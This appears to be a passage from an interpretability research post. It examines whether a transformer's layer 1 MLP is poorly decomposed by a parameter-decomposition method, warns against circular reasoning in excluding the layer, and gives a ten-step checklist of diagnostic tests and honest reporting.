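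The suspicion of pathology applies to the whole of transformer layer 1, but at least some of its attention half seems sound. One query subcomponent is important on 96.7% of tokens and seems to make the model attend to recent ones. When Bushnaq and colleagues deleted it, attention to recent tokens dropped sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly. Deleting any other query subcomponent made no distinguishable difference.

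A poor decomposition seems the most likely explanation. Layer 1 has few alive parts for the rank of its matrices, the penalties favor dropping weakly important parts, and the decomposition as a whole breaks down under a strong adversary. But only the low count is specific to the layer 1 MLP, and it would look the same if the MLP did very little. The interaction measure could easily be responsible for much of the effect too, and this is the easiest explanation to check. There is no direct evidence yet that the model itself mixes its computations in this MLP, though nothing published rules it out.

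### Arguing in a circle

Calling layer 1 badly decomposed and leaving it out of the conclusions is circular if the only reason is that the layer looks complicated. Suppose a researcher expects few interactions between unrelated circuits, counts every layer with few interactions as support, and blames the decomposition for every layer with many. No result could then count against the expectation. Dropping layer 1 would also turn a mixed result from four layers into a unanimous result from three.

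Bushnaq and colleagues don't go that far, and their suspicion has some independent basis. They speculate that parts tend to interact in simple ways because they are so removable, since it is hard for many parts to be removable in any combination when many of them interact. VPD's training should therefore reduce interactions, and training may have gone badly in a layer where they remain high. The same reasoning makes layer 0's low scores less reassuring, because they may partly be a product of the training.

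A low interaction count doesn't show that a split is correct either. If we split an Up matrix neuron by neuron, each part writes to only one neuron, and no two parts share a neuron. Every interaction score between different parts is therefore zero, in layer 1 as in any other layer. If we chose the decomposition with the lowest interaction scores, we would always choose this one, however many neurons each token needed.

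A layer's decomposition should be judged by evidence that doesn't involve interactions, such as its errors when only that layer is masked, its agreement between seeds, and how well it predicts the effect of deletions. The thresholds for passing should be set before anyone looks at the interaction plots, and the same checks should apply to every layer. If layer 1 fails them and the others pass, there is good reason to distrust its interactions. If it passes and still has many interactions, they probably come from the model rather than the decomposition.

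### A checklist for a suspicious layer

The cheap checks come first, and the ones that need new training come last.

1. **Count before judging.** For every layer, record the alive parts and L0 of each matrix, and the share of interaction scores above two or three thresholds chosen in advance.
2. **Clean up the matrix.** Leave out the dead parts and count again, then leave out parts that are important on more than about 90% of tokens. Also count the high-scoring pairs among the parts that are important on the same token, because the overall share falls automatically as more rare parts come alive.
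3. **Delete the whole MLP from the original model.** If the loss barely rises, the layer does little on this text, and a small number of alive parts is no cause for concern.
4. **Test the layer by itself.** With all other matrices intact, keep only the important parts of its Up and Down matrices and measure the damage. Then let a new adversary attack the unimportant parts for 20, 80 and 320 steps, and compare the results with those of the other layers.
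5. **Look for double jobs.** Read each part's strongest examples separately for positive and negative activations. It is best if the reader doesn't know which layer the parts come from.
6. **Measure some interactions exactly.** Compute mixed differences in the MLP's output on a sample of tokens. Layer 1 is a cheap place to do this. After subtracting its two nearly constant attention parts, it has at most 17 active parts on an average token, so even if 16 of them were in the Up matrix, all the pairs would take only 137 runs of the MLP layer.
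7. **Repeat the count on other runs.** Use different seeds and different numbers of subcomponents, and check whether the same parts interact as well as whether the totals agree.
8. **Change the penalties.** Double the frequency coefficient and lower the importance coefficient until L0 returns to its old value. In a separate run, halve the importance coefficient. Compare the runs at equal damage to the output, since a penalty strong enough to kill all but one part would also remove every interaction. Decomposing only the suspicious layer's two MLP matrices should make these runs cheaper.
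9. **Try another description.** Compare the layer's parts with its neurons at equal damage. If the neurons need no more parts per token and are as easy to label, use them for that layer.
10. **If the cause is still unclear, report that.** Give the counts and thresholds, list which tests were run and what they found, and name the explanations that remain. Include the layer in every figure for the whole model, and give the figure without it alongside. Don't claim to know how many mechanisms the layer has or how strongly they interact. The measured effects of deleting particular parts can still be reported, because they don't depend on the rest of the split being right. For layer 1, such a report would currently state that its MLP has at most 462 alive subcomponents and an unusually busy interaction plot from one run, and that the cause is unknown.
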